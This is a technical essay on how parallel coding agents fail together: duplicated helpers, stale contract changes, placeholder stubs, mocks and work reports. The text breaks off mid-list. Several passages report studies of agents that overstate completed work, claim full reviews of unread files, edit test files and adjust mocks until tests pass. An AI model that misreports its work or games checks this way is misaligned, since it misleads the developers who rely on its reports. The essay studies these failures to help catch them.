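Programs that search for duplicated code, called clone detectors, are much older than coding agents. Researchers usually sort clones into four types. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, type 2 clones can also differ in names, and type 3 clones can also differ in some of their statements. Type 4 clones do the same thing in different ways. For example, one might multiply x by y while the other adds up x copies of y. Copying and pasting tends to produce the first three types, and most detectors were designed to find those.

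Agents that can't see each other's code can't copy it, so any duplicates they produce are written independently. *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, 2010) tested duplicate-code detectors on 109 versions of a function that separates valid email addresses from invalid ones. Students had written the versions independently, and all of them passed the same tests. An ideal detector would have matched every version with every other. The better of two detectors fully matched 0.8% of the pairs it examined and found some shared fragment in 9.7%, even with settings deliberately so loose that they would have produced too many false alarms for everyday use.

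*How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* notes that this experiment used only one specification and one language, Java. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (2021) reports a similar result from a different kind of test. A program rewrote code without changing its behaviour, and over 90% of the rewritten clones could get past traditional detectors.

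The rounding helpers would also escape detection because they are too short. Juergens and colleagues normally set their detector to ignore matches shorter than 10 to 15 statements, and each helper has only one statement.

Language models can compare what two pieces of code do. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could identify pairs of programs that were clones. On solutions to programming-contest problems, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.943. F1 combines the share of clones found with the share of reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The models did much worse on functions from open-source Java software, especially when the two versions looked different. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

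Two difficulties would remain even with a better model. The first is the number of comparisons. Because 2,000 functions form about two million pairs, a tool needs a fast way to pick out likely candidates, such as the vectors that Huang and colleagues used. The second is the question put to the model. In one of the prompts that Zhu and colleagues tested, the model has to judge whether two pieces of code solve identical problems "with the same inputs and outputs". For the rounding helpers, the correct answer is no, because they differ at 12.5. A detector that looks for exact equivalence would therefore discard the pair that causes the fault and report pairs that are harmless for now.

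Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, in *Clone Detection Beyond Copy&Paste*, argue for running the code instead of comparing its text. The two helpers return the same results for 12.3, 12.7 and 13.5, so they are probably duplicates. They return different results for 12.5, so a person needs to decide how to handle that case. This works well for small functions that only compute a value. It is harder for code that needs a database, and running `charge` on random cards would be unsafe.

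### Registers of ownership

Instead of finding duplicates afterwards, a project can keep a register that lists each shared component, its location and the agent responsible for it. In the web shop, an entry might be:

```
round_cents(x)    shared/money.py    owner: catalogue    12.5 → 13
```

The benchmark by Ma and colleagues offers some support for a short list like this. With one model and harness, agents given no information about earlier sessions called 30.0% of the relevant functions from those sessions. Agents given a list of the functions' names, inputs, outputs and behaviour called 67.8%, and agents given the complete source code called 29.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not. Agents with the list also explored less, and their reuse of library functions, which the list did not cover, fell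 from 58.9% to 50.5%. An incomplete list may therefore discourage agents from looking for whatever it leaves out.

Parallel agents also need to see new entries while they work. If the register is an ordinary file in the repository, a new entry reaches the other worktrees only after a merge. Grite avoids this by keeping its records outside the working files and combining entries from different agents. In Sarkar's comparison, two agents each added a label to the same record. Grite kept both, while a simple file-based tracker kept only the last version written and lost the other label.

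Reserving files is not enough to prevent duplicated components. Sverre mentions MCP Agent Mail, a tool that lets agents claim files before editing them. That can prevent agents from overwriting each other's files, but the two rounding helpers are in different files, so each agent could reserve its own file without learning that the other helper exists.

Some teams combine a rule against duplicate code with regular cleanup. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. It then wrote down a set of principles, one of which was to prefer shared utility packages to helpers that an agent writes for itself, and had Codex regularly search for violations and propose corrections. Carlini gave one of the compiler agents the job of merging duplicate code. Neither Lopopolo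 nor Carlini reports how many duplicates remained. Some duplication is deliberate. Lopopolo's team had Codex rewrite parts of some public libraries so that the agents could inspect and test the code themselves.

A cleaning agent that finds both rounding helpers still has to choose between 12 and 13, and the code doesn't show which the shop's owner wants. A register would settle the choice in advance if the agents used it. But an agent that types `round(x)` inside a longer function may not think of it as a component, and so may never look for an entry or add one.

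## Contract changes that reach some workstreams and not others

A complete contract and an up-to-date register help only agents that have the current version. Contracts change during the work for ordinary reasons, such as when the web shop discovers late that its bank requires a reference number.

A change that reaches only some of the agents usually causes trouble like this:

1. All agents start from the same commit and the same contract.
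2. A producer changes its interface, or a rule that goes with it, and updates its own tests to match.
3. Some consumers learn of the change, because they start after the merge or receive a message.
4. Other consumers are already at work. Their worktrees contain the old contract and the old producer, so everything they read and run agrees with the old version.
5. The stale consumers finish and pass their tests.
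6. Git merges the new producer with the stale consumers. Their edits do not overlap, so it reports no conflict.

Even a careful agent can miss the change because of step 4. A billing agent can run an integration test against the real catalogue instead of relying on its mocks, but its worktree still has the old catalogue, so the test passes.

*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally describes what happens when somebody else updates a project after an agent has started a task. If the agent doesn't know about the update, its picture of the project no longer matches the actual state. To test whether agents can recover, the researchers rolled back functions in 21 Python projects and had agents find and repair the mismatch. The best of seven models, all now old, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded in 28.18% of cases when working alone. The cause was harder to find when the outdated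 code was in an imported dependency. Llama 3.3 70B located the right file in 47.33% of those cases and in 80.67% of the others. Every case also involved a failing test or an error, which a silent failure does not provide.

### Cents become euros

Suppose the web shop's contract has closed the gap that once led to a charge of €1,999:

```
get_price(item)        returns a number of cents
charge(card, amount)   amount is a number of euros
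```

Billing adds up the prices, divides the total by 100 and passes the result to `charge`. While the billing agent is writing this code, the catalogue agent changes `get_price` to return euros, because the supplier's price lists are in euros, and updates the contract. The product page agent starts after that change and reads the new contract, but the billing agent started before it and is still working from the old one.

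1. The catalogue returns 19.99 for the mug. Its updated test expects 19.99 and passes.
2. In billing's test, the mock of `get_price` still returns 1999. Billing divides by 100, the mock of `charge` receives 19.99, and the test passes.
3. Git merges the folders without a conflict.
4. A customer sees a mug for €19.99 and buys it. Billing divides 19.99 by 100, and the card pays €0.20.

A type checker reports no error, because `get_price` returns a number in both versions and dividing a number by 100 is valid. If the contract distinguished whole numbers from decimals, a checker could detect the changed return type, but `get_price(item) / 100` would still be valid Python for both types. The checker would report an error only if billing had declared that a price must be a whole number.

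This fault could also last longer than the earlier one, because a customer charged 20 cents for a mug has less reason to complain than one charged €1,999.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a similar change in the opposite direction with live agents. A producer replaced an invoice field `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents, while a consumer in another worktree wrote a function that adds up invoices. The files merged cleanly, but the consumer was wrong in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in all five runs each with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. When Muku repeated the experiment with two, four and eight consumers of the same field, all of them were stale.

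That failure rate follows from the set-up, because the new field's name appeared nowhere in the consumer's worktree and no model could have worked it out. A second set of runs is more informative. In these, the consumer was warned that a teammate might be editing the file, but it still failed every time. The agents' replies show that they knew something might change, but they had only the old field to write against.

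### Changes of form and changes of meaning

How loudly a stale consumer fails depends on what the producer changed:

| What changes | In the web shop | What a stale component does |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_price` becomes `price_of` | Stops with an error when the call runs, or fails to compile |
| Required arguments | `get_price(item)` becomes `get_price(item, currency)` | Usually the same |
| Return type | A number becomes an object with an amount and a currency | Usually stops at the first calculation, but may print or store the object without an error |
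| Meaning, with the same form | Cents become euros | Runs and charges the wrong amount |
| A rule that other code must keep | Whoever changes a price must also clear a stored copy | Runs and leaves the old price in use |

Researchers who study software libraries call changes to names, arguments or types "syntactic", and changes that leave the interface intact "behavioural". Tools that read code without running it detect syntactic changes fairly accurately but cannot reliably detect behavioural ones, according to *Client--Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025).

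Behavioural changes are common. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies of library changes that break existing programs. In one study of 1,519 such changes in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, 68.1% were behavioural and only 7.3% were renames. The review also describes a case in which the developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, changed the default value of one setting. The accuracy of a program that relied on the default rose from 0.05 to 0.82, although the program itself had not changed. These figures describe published libraries, and agents in a shared repository may produce a different mix.

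The programming language also affects whether a contract change raises an error. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls that used lodash, a JavaScript library, to pick three random venues. A later version of lodash ignored the number three and returned a single venue. Many languages would reject the extra argument, but JavaScript accepts it. The plugin got an empty list of venues and failed six tests, and the error messages named only the test file.

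Agents change interfaces, but not more often than people overall. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched pull requests to Python projects for 17 patterns that can break callers, such as a removed function or a new parameter. It found at least one in 3.45% of the files that agents changed and in 7.40% of those that people changed. Agents had the higher rate in refactoring, which reorganises code and should leave its behaviour alone (6.72% against 4.36%), and in routine chores (9.35% against 4.95%). Agents may not report an interface change made during work that was only meant to tidy the code. The study covered only changes of form, so it would have missed a switch from cents to euros, and it did not check whether anything called the changed code.

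### How one change spreads

The stale component is often not the only one that goes wrong. Suppose three further components use the total that billing calculates:

```
catalogue → product page
catalogue → billing → payments
            billing → shipping
            billing → sales report
```

The product page uses the new contract and shows €19.99, but billing still uses the old one. A customer who buys five mugs should pay €99.95, but billing calculates €1.00 after rounding.

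- Payments charges €1.00, which is a valid amount.
- Shipping is free from €50, so the customer has to pay postage.
- The sales report shows a hundredth of the shop's turnover.

Each of these three components receives a number of euros from billing, as its contract requires, so none of them is stale, and comparing billing with payments or shipping would find no mismatch. A message to everyone who calls `get_price` would not reach them either, because only billing and the product page call it. In libraries, such indirect dependencies are the largest single source of breaks that affect users, according to the review by Chen and colleagues.

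The first complaint may be about postage, two steps away from the cause. An agent assigned to fix the postage could multiply the total by 100 in the shipping code. Shipping would then work until somebody fixed billing, and then almost every order would qualify for free delivery.

Tracing a fault to its source is also hard when a library changes. In the 100 broken upgrades that Chen and colleagues collected for *Who Broke Me?*, the old and new library versions typically differed by more than 100,000 lines, while a failing test typically used five of the library's functions. Agents that knew nothing about the upgrade mostly did not look at the library. The researchers' tool runs the failing test once with each version and looks for calls that return different values. In the web shop, it would identify `get_price`, which returns 1999 in one run and 19.99 in the other. The method raised the average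 share of successful repairs by up to 17% relative to an agent without it. But it requires a failing test, and each broken consumer still needs its own repair.

### A benchmark for stale agents

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark called STALE to measure failures of this kind. Their introductory example also concerns prices. A service reads and writes prices directly in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price that somebody has looked up, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes the copy whenever a price changes. Agent B, who cannot see this, adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing to the database. In the merged program, the two collide:

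| Step | Database | Cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cut it to 80 with agent B's function | 80 | 100 | |
| Look it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 instead of 80 |

Agent A added a cache without removing or renaming anything. Every price change must now delete the cached copy, but agent B's function changes the price without deleting it.

The measure in STALE counts tests that fail only on the combination. Each agent writes a patch, meaning a set of changes, without seeing the other's work. A program then runs one set of tests on each patch alone and on the merged patches. Let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of tests that fail with patch 1 or patch 2 alone, and F_blind the set that fails after the merge. Then

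Δ_blind = | F_blind \ (F₁ ∪ F₂) |,

which is the number of tests in F_blind that are in neither F₁ nor F₂. If test 3 fails with patch 1 alone, and tests 3, 7 and 8 fail after the merge, Δ_blind is 2. Tests 7 and 8 may fail for the same reason, so Xia and colleagues also record simply whether Δ_blind is above zero, in which case they speak of interference. They include a pair only if each patch passes the tests for its own task. The merge uses exactly the patches that they tested alone, so a difference between two runs of an agent cannot affect the result.

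The synthetic tier, one of three in the benchmark, tests the mechanism under controlled conditions. Xia and colleagues added four small functions to a copy of Django, a Python framework for websites, and had an agent write code that called them. While the agent worked, a script renamed some or all of the functions, added a required argument or changed the return type. With renames and new arguments, Δ_blind equalled the number of changed functions in every run. Agents that saw the finished change beforehand had no failures with renames or new arguments, but averaged 0.13 failures per run when the return type had changed.

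The mined tier is built from 685 merged Django pull requests. The researchers formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common, then kept the 417 whose patches merged cleanly and whose tests worked from a shared starting point. A model then solved both tasks in each pair separately. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference, in the form of a single failing test.

The constructed tier uses planted changes to 12 existing Django functions, such as one that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. In each run, a script renamed a function, gave it a new required argument or wrapped its result in an object, while GPT-5.5 wrote a new feature that used the old version. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs, with three runs for each of the 36 combinations of function and change.

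### Two grading errors

The researchers' first count for the mined pairs was much higher, and both reasons are easy mistakes for anyone who tests agents' work.

One was that agents sometimes edited test files. The benchmark's own tests then could not always be applied in the same way, and the results of different runs were not comparable. The other was that each patch alone faced only the tests for its own task, while the merged patches faced the tests for both. Take a test that belongs to task A and that patch B breaks without any help from patch A:

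| Procedure | Patch A alone | Patch B alone | Merged | Counted as interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Passes | Not run | Fails | Yes |
| Corrected | Passes | Fails | Fails | No |

Patch B is faulty on its own here, but the first procedure reveals the fault only after the merge, so it looks like a conflict between the patches. Xia and colleagues corrected this by discarding the agents' changes to test files and running the full test suite every time. Nearly all the measured interference then disappeared.

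A team can make the same mistake if it tests each branch with only that branch's tests, then tests the merged code with every branch's tests. It may then spend time on coordination when the failure was caused by one agent breaking an existing feature.

### Why 1 in 834 and 105 in 108 are not frequencies

Neither result shows how often parallel agents break each other's work in practice. People may have already made the mined pull requests compatible during development and review. The researchers also removed many likely clashes by rejecting pairs whose patches conflicted textually, about 36% of the pairs in one representative batch. Every remaining pair had to share a file, which excludes faults like the one in the web shop, where the catalogue and billing agents work in separate folders.

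The constructed tasks, by contrast, overstate how often these failures occur. The script made a change that breaks existing callers, and the task required the agent to call the changed function, so a blind agent was almost bound to fail. The changes were also of kinds that a simple test of the merged code would usually catch. The tier contains none of the more dangerous kind, such as the price cache in the introductory example. To measure the real frequency, researchers would need records of parallel agents' work from before anybody reviewed or repaired it, as Xia and colleagues point out.

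STALE is more informative about what a stale agent needs. In the constructed tier, a short message describing the finished change prevented failure in 89 of 108 runs. In the synthetic tier, messages of about 130 tokens cut the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04. Many of the remaining failures in the constructed tier were textual conflicts. When a function had gained a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the function itself, and Git reported a conflict with the script's edit. Among runs that merged cleanly, the message prevented failure in 93%.

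A script with exact information about the changes generated these messages. Messages that agents write themselves mid-task may come later or be less complete.

### Additive and breaking changes

The simplest remedy is to change the contract in a way that leaves stale consumers working, such as by adding a function or an optional parameter. These additive changes differ from breaking changes, which make existing consumers fail.

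Google's *Backwards compatibility* gives rules for telling breaking changes from safe ones. New functions and fields are generally safe, but a new required field in a request is not. A rename is breaking because it counts as a removal plus an addition. Changing the format of an existing value is also breaking. Google distinguishes three kinds of compatibility: old code still compiles and runs, old programs can still exchange data with new ones, and old code still gets what a reasonable developer would expect. Switching an amount from cents to euros preserves the first two but violates the third.

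Some changes that look additive still break consumers. Google gives the example of a service that returned all results at once and later adds an optional page size. If the default is smaller than the full list, an old consumer receives the first page and treats it as the full list. Agent A's cache causes a similar problem because the existing functions keep their form, but code that writes to the database must now also keep the cache current.

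Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give the example of an order status that is at first either "active" or "cancelled". "Cancelled" includes orders that the shop closed because nobody paid in time. Later those orders get their own status, "expired". The change adds a value, but it also narrows the meaning of "cancelled", so a report written for the old statuses that counts cancelled orders will silently leave out the expired ones.

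An additive change is quick to make. The catalogue agent can add a function for prices in euros within minutes, and nobody has to stop. But the contract keeps growing, with old and new ways of doing the same thing. Google wrote its rules for services that cannot control when their consumers update, and it tells teams that write both sides of an interface to consider their own requirements. Agents in one repository often write both sides, so they can make more breaking changes, provided somebody updates every consumer.

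### Version numbers

Consumers can see from a version number that a contract has changed. Under Semantic Versioning, a widely used convention, a version has three parts, as in 2.4.1. The first part goes up for incompatible changes, the second for compatible additions and the third for compatible bug fixes. A program that uses version 2 of a library can keep using that version until somebody adapts the program to version 3.

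This protection depends on the consumer choosing when to upgrade, which it can't do in a shared repository. Once the new catalogue is merged into the main branch, billing runs with it, whichever version the billing agent worked from. A version number can still help if each agent records which version of the contract it used, because the integrator can then compare numbers before merging. A harness can enforce this, as *AECP* does by marking consumers stale.

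Not every stale task needs to start again. Wang and Liu describe what should happen to work in progress when the order-status contract moves from version 3 to version 4. A backend task that already uses version 4 continues. A task on the client program, which still treats every closed order as cancelled, needs its plan revised to match the new contract. An analysis of payments that arrive after the deadline needs new tests, because the old results assumed the old statuses. A task that was filling in old records stops, because the new rules have made it pointless. Wang and Liu offer this as an illustration and have not tested it on a real project.

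Someone also has to recognise that a change is incompatible before raising the version number. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, library developers often get this wrong, and releases whose numbers supposedly signal compatibility regularly break programs. A catalogue agent that considers the switch to euros a correction might raise only the last part of the version number.

A team can require a second agent to check every interface change. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let teams of agents propose their own working rules after repeated problems, and one team adopted this requirement. Across 180 runs comparing teams with and without self-proposed rules, the share of requirement groups that the finished programs fully met rose from 14.06% to 19.76% with the rules, and token use rose by 70%. Both figures cover everything the teams adopted, so the effect of interface review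 alone is unknown.

### Keeping the old and new interface side by side

If a breaking change is necessary, the producer can spread it over several steps. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the method to Joshua Kerievsky, who presented it in 2010. ("Contract" here means to shrink.) In the web shop, it would work like this:

1. **Expand.** The catalogue agent adds `get_price_eur`, which returns 19.99, and leaves `get_price` as it is. Billing still receives 1999 cents and charges €19.99.
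2. **Migrate.** Billing switches to `get_price_eur` and stops dividing by 100, both in the same commit. Other consumers switch whenever they are ready.
3. **Contract.** Once nothing calls `get_price`, the catalogue agent deletes it.

The merged shop charges the right amount at every stage, whichever consumers have switched. The new name also means that if somebody overlooks a consumer, deleting `get_price` causes a missing-function error instead of a charge of €0.20. The method replaces a silent change of meaning with a removal, which causes a visible error.

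Companies use a similar approach for services with outside customers. *Microservice API Patterns* describes a business software vendor that includes both the old and new interfaces in an update so that existing customers can switch later. Thoughtworks' *API expand-contract* (2021) reports that the step-by-step method is familiar from databases and code but little used for interfaces between programs, where Thoughtworks more often saw complicated versioning schemes.

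### What migration costs when agents work in minutes

Hodgson (2023) gives several reasons not to change everything at once: the system has to go offline, mobile apps and outside customers cannot all update at the same moment, and a failed change is hard to undo under pressure. None of these applies to a web shop that agents are still building. Pausing all the agents for ten minutes to make the change everywhere may take the least effort.

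Suppose eight agents are ten minutes into half-hour tasks when the catalogue agent wants to switch to euros, and two of the eight use `get_price`. The options compare as follows:

| Option | Immediate cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restart all eight | 80 agent-minutes of lost work | Nothing else |
| Restart the two consumers | 20 agent-minutes | A reliable list of consumers |
| Postpone the change until all eight finish | 20 minutes' delay for the catalogue | Rewriting two finished consumers |
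| Add `get_price_eur` now | Almost none | Two migrations and a removal later |

An agent can rewrite a few calls quickly, but nobody can safely delete the old function until the slowest agent has merged, which can take longer. A search of the main branch doesn't find calls in unmerged worktrees. If the catalogue agent deletes `get_price` too early, an agent that started before the migration can still merge a new call to it, much as in Hamano's example of the renamed function.

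Faster agents do not necessarily make stale work rarer. If breaking changes arrive at random, c per hour on average, and a task takes L hours, the probability that at least one change arrives during the task is

1 − e^(−cL).

With one change every two hours and half-hour tasks, cL is 0.25 and the probability is about 0.22. If agents finish their tasks twice as fast but also change interfaces twice as often, both values stay the same.

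Until the last step, developers must also keep two price functions consistent. It is safest to have one call the other, so that the price logic exists in only one place. Developers often put off removing the old function, and Chen and colleagues note in their review that functions marked for removal frequently stay in use for a long time. While both exist, an agent searching the repository for a way to get a price may choose the old one, especially if more of the existing code uses it.

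A new rule such as agent A's needs a different sequence, because there is no old function to keep. Agent A could first add a function that deletes a cached price. The function would do nothing yet, because there is no cache. Next, everyone who writes prices to the database would add a call to it, including agent B once the bulk update has merged. Only then would agent A switch the cache on. A forgotten call is harmless until the cache is on, but after that it causes the fault in the example, without a missing-name error to reveal it.

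## Placeholder components that pass as real

The empty function that agent A adds before the cache exists is a stub. If agent A later turns on the cache but forgets to fill in the function, every call to it still succeeds, and customers keep seeing old prices.

Parallel work depends on stubs. The billing agent's program calls `charge` and will not start unless it has something to import. If the integrator (whoever combines the pieces) first commits a stub for every component, all the agents can begin at once. The project builds from the start, and a compiler can already check that each call has the right arguments.

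Some stubs raise an error when called, which takes one line in Python (`raise NotImplementedError`). These stubs are noticed quickly, but the billing agent cannot run a purchase past them. A stub that returns a plausible value lets the agent try the whole checkout, but it can also stay in the finished shop unnoticed.

### A charge function that always returns "paid"

Suppose the contract says that `charge(card, amount)` takes euros and returns "paid" or "declined". Before the agents start, the integrator commits this stub as `payments/charge.py`:

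```
def charge(card, amount):
    return "paid"
```

1. The billing agent imports `charge` from that file and marks an order as paid when the status is "paid". Its tests pass, whether they use a mock of `charge` or the stub itself.
2. The payments agent writes a client for the bank in `payments/bank.py` and tests it with a mock bank. These tests pass too.
3. The payments agent never changes `charge` to use the bank client. It may have run out of time, as most subagents did in the seqtk run, or it may have treated the client as the whole task. It reports that payments are complete.
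4. Git merges the branches. Nobody has edited `payments/charge.py`, so the stub stays. The program builds because every import finds its file.
5. A customer buys the mug. The shop shows "paid" and ships it, but no money leaves the card.

This customer has no reason to complain at all. The shop finds out when somebody compares its orders with the bank statement.

Testing the merged shop helps only if the correct result differs from what the stub returns:

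| Test of the merged shop | Result with the stub |
|---|---|
| A valid card gives "paid" | Passes |
| A paid order goes to shipping | Passes |
| An expired card gives "declined" | Fails |
| The bank's test account receives €19.99 | Fails |

### Empty files and unconnected code

In *Contract-Coding*, Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026) built a system whose agents write a program's files in parallel from a shared contract, and compared it with other tools on five small games. In about 40% of cases, they found the right folders and files, but important files such as `entities/player.py` contained only placeholder comments or an empty class.

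This finding is about MetaGPT, one of the older tools in the comparison, not the parallel system. In MetaGPT, agents with roles such as "architect" and "engineer" work one after another. The 40% comes from an inspection of failed programs for the hardest task, a dungeon game of 15 to 25 files. Lin and colleagues ran each tool ten times per task, so 40% is probably about four programs. MetaGPT ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a context window limited to 16,000 tokens.

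Lin and colleagues suspect that the later agents kept their output short because nothing required them to write more. They did not test this, and the small window may also have played a part. Their own system checks whether every task in the contract has matching code and reschedules any task that doesn't. A check that only looked for a class named `Player` in the right file would accept the placeholder `class Player: pass`, so the system also has an agent review each file against the contract.

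In *Decalage* (2026), 27.8% of the functions that small language models generated were stubs. Most had empty bodies, and some had a comment such as "in a real implementation" in place of logic.

Stronger tools can finish a component but fail to connect it to the rest of the system. In programs written by Trae, a commercial coding tool, Lin and colleagues found fully written `StateManager` classes that the main game loop never created or called. Similarly, the payments agent's bank client is complete, but a customer's purchase never reaches it.

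### Checks that stop short of the user's path

Unconnected code also caused many of the failures in a larger study. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) tested 12 recent models on 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects. Each task adds requirements in stages. For example, a user of a drawing program first asks for a way to create connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. The tests at each stage cover the new behaviour, all earlier requests, and the program's original features.

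All the models worked in Claude Code, under three arrangements:

| What the agent received | Runs that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| The complete specification at the start | 40.3% |
| One stage at a time | 51.6% |
| One stage at a time, with up to two failure reports per stage | 64.1% |

In the third arrangement, 263 of 732 runs failed. The researchers examined the requests, edits and test results of every failed run. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent had skipped a relevant check on the path a user would take, or had checked a substitute such as a helper or a stub. In one case, an agent tested an internal merge routine while the live endpoint still ran the old code. In 57 of the 263 failures, the main cause was that the new logic existed but the real interface did not use it.

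Each run was one continuing session that built on its own earlier work, so these results do not directly cover agents building components in parallel. The 75.3% is a share of failed runs; the same 198 runs are 27% of all 732. Feng and colleagues did not label the successful runs, and some of those may have skipped the same checks. The figure therefore does not measure how much skipping a check raises the risk of failure.

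Working in parallel adds an obstacle, because no agent can trace a web shop purchase from the product page to the bank until the others have merged their code.

### Mocks that differ from the real component

Agents have to test against stand-ins, such as mocks, until the real components are available. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

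Hora and Robbes searched test code for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They checked a sample of 100 commits by hand and found that 94 did add such stand-ins. They identified agents by the author information in a commit, so commits by agents not identified there were counted as non-agent commits. The count does not measure how many of the mocks were unnecessary or wrong.

Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, tested whether agents' mocks behave as they should. They removed all mock-related code from 165 sets of tests for Java and Python code and had agents write it again. The agents could not see the real dependencies' code, much as a parallel agent cannot see a component that is still being built.

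When an agent finished in time, nearly all its tests passed, but its mocks often differed from the reference versions. On the Python tasks, three agent harnesses running the same model averaged an F1 score of 0.49 for the mocks' canned answers and 0.45 for the checks on calls the mocks received. Six models without a harness averaged 0.68 and 0.72. When the agents had more time, more tests passed, but the mocks were no closer to the reference.

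Low scores do not always mean bad tests. A mock can differ from the reference and still serve its purpose, and tasks that ran out of time also lowered the agents' scores. But an agent that can run its tests may keep adjusting a mock until they pass, even if the mock does not behave like the real component.

Ning and colleagues illustrate the checks on calls with their own example, a `charge` function that asks a bank to authorise a payment and tries up to three times if the bank does not answer. In the test, a mock bank times out once and then accepts. A correct `charge` stops after the second request, but a faulty one sends a third even though the bank has already accepted the payment. Both versions return success, so a test that checks only the returned value misses the fault that counting the requests would catch.

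### Reports of finished work

If a placeholder passes the tests, the integrator may still learn of it from the owner's report, provided the report is accurate.

In one conversation from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 items were complete. In the next message, the developer pasted an error showing that the database had no column called `extra_ips`.

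*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents in real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Some of these claims are minor, such as a wrong count of to-do files, so the figure is not the share of reports that conceal unfinished work.

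The researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its startup with a mock client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

Adding subagents does not solve the problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues had 12 models review collections of files that fit in their context windows (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

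In another experiment with six of the models, requiring them to use subagents led to more complete reviews. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose it. The researchers had designed the tasks to be demanding, and reviewing files is different from building components, so these rates may not carry over to parallel coding. Smyth and colleagues also point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A main agent could therefore pass a payments subagent's false "complete" on to a person without ever looking at `charge`.

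Admissions of unfinished work seem more dependable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the record. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

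A second model can check a report against the log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this claim by claim. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report, it found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. However, such a detector checks the report, not the software. If the payments agent accurately reports that its bank client passed its tests with a mock bank, the detector has no false claim to find, even though `charge` is still a stub.

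### 911 tests passed and 29 skipped

An accurate test report can still mislead someone who reads only the totals. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, a first-hand account by a developer who runs several agents at once, describes a near miss. An agent had added a security feature to a shared database to stop queries from one workspace from reading another's data. The developer had authorised the change to merge automatically once the tests passed. In the test run, 911 tests passed, 29 were skipped and none failed.

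The 29 skipped tests needed a live PostgreSQL database, and one of them was the only test of the new isolation. When that test later ran, it failed because the queries used a superuser account, and PostgreSQL does not apply this kind of restriction to superusers.

The agent had written real code rather than a placeholder, but for those queries the code had the same effect as none at all. The developer credits the discovery to the agent's report, in which the agent said that nobody had yet checked the feature against a live database and gave the command for doing so. A main agent that shortened this report to "all tests pass" would have removed the warning.

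A merge rule that requires only zero failures would have allowed the change. A rule that required 95% of tests to run and pass would also have allowed it, because 911 of 940 (97%) did. The rule has to name the new feature's tests and require that they run.

### Searching for placeholders

The most direct way to find placeholders is to search the merged code for empty functions, functions that only return a constant, and comments such as "TODO". The search takes seconds, doesn't require running the system, and would find the `charge` stub. *AECP* includes a check for leftover stubs.

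Many finished functions look like placeholders. For example, a shop with free delivery may have a function that always returns a fee of zero. The search also misses placeholders that do a little work, such as a `charge` function that checks the length of the card number before returning "paid", and finished components that no other code calls.

A test with real dependencies catches more. For example, a tester buys a mug through the shop's own pages and then checks that the money has arrived in the bank's test account. This exposes an empty `charge`, a half-written one or an unconnected bank client. But it covers only the purchases somebody thinks to try. If `charge` handles credit cards properly but returns "paid" for every gift card, buying a mug by credit card will not reveal the fault. Such tests are also the first to be left out when a database or bank connection is unavailable, as the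 29 skipped tests were.

### Removing a component's behaviour

Another approach is to break the code on purpose and see whether any test fails. Niedermayr and colleagues introduced a drastic version of this in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016). A tool deletes the body of a method and reruns the tests. If the tests run the method but all still pass, the method is "pseudo-tested".

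The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the methods that the tests run.
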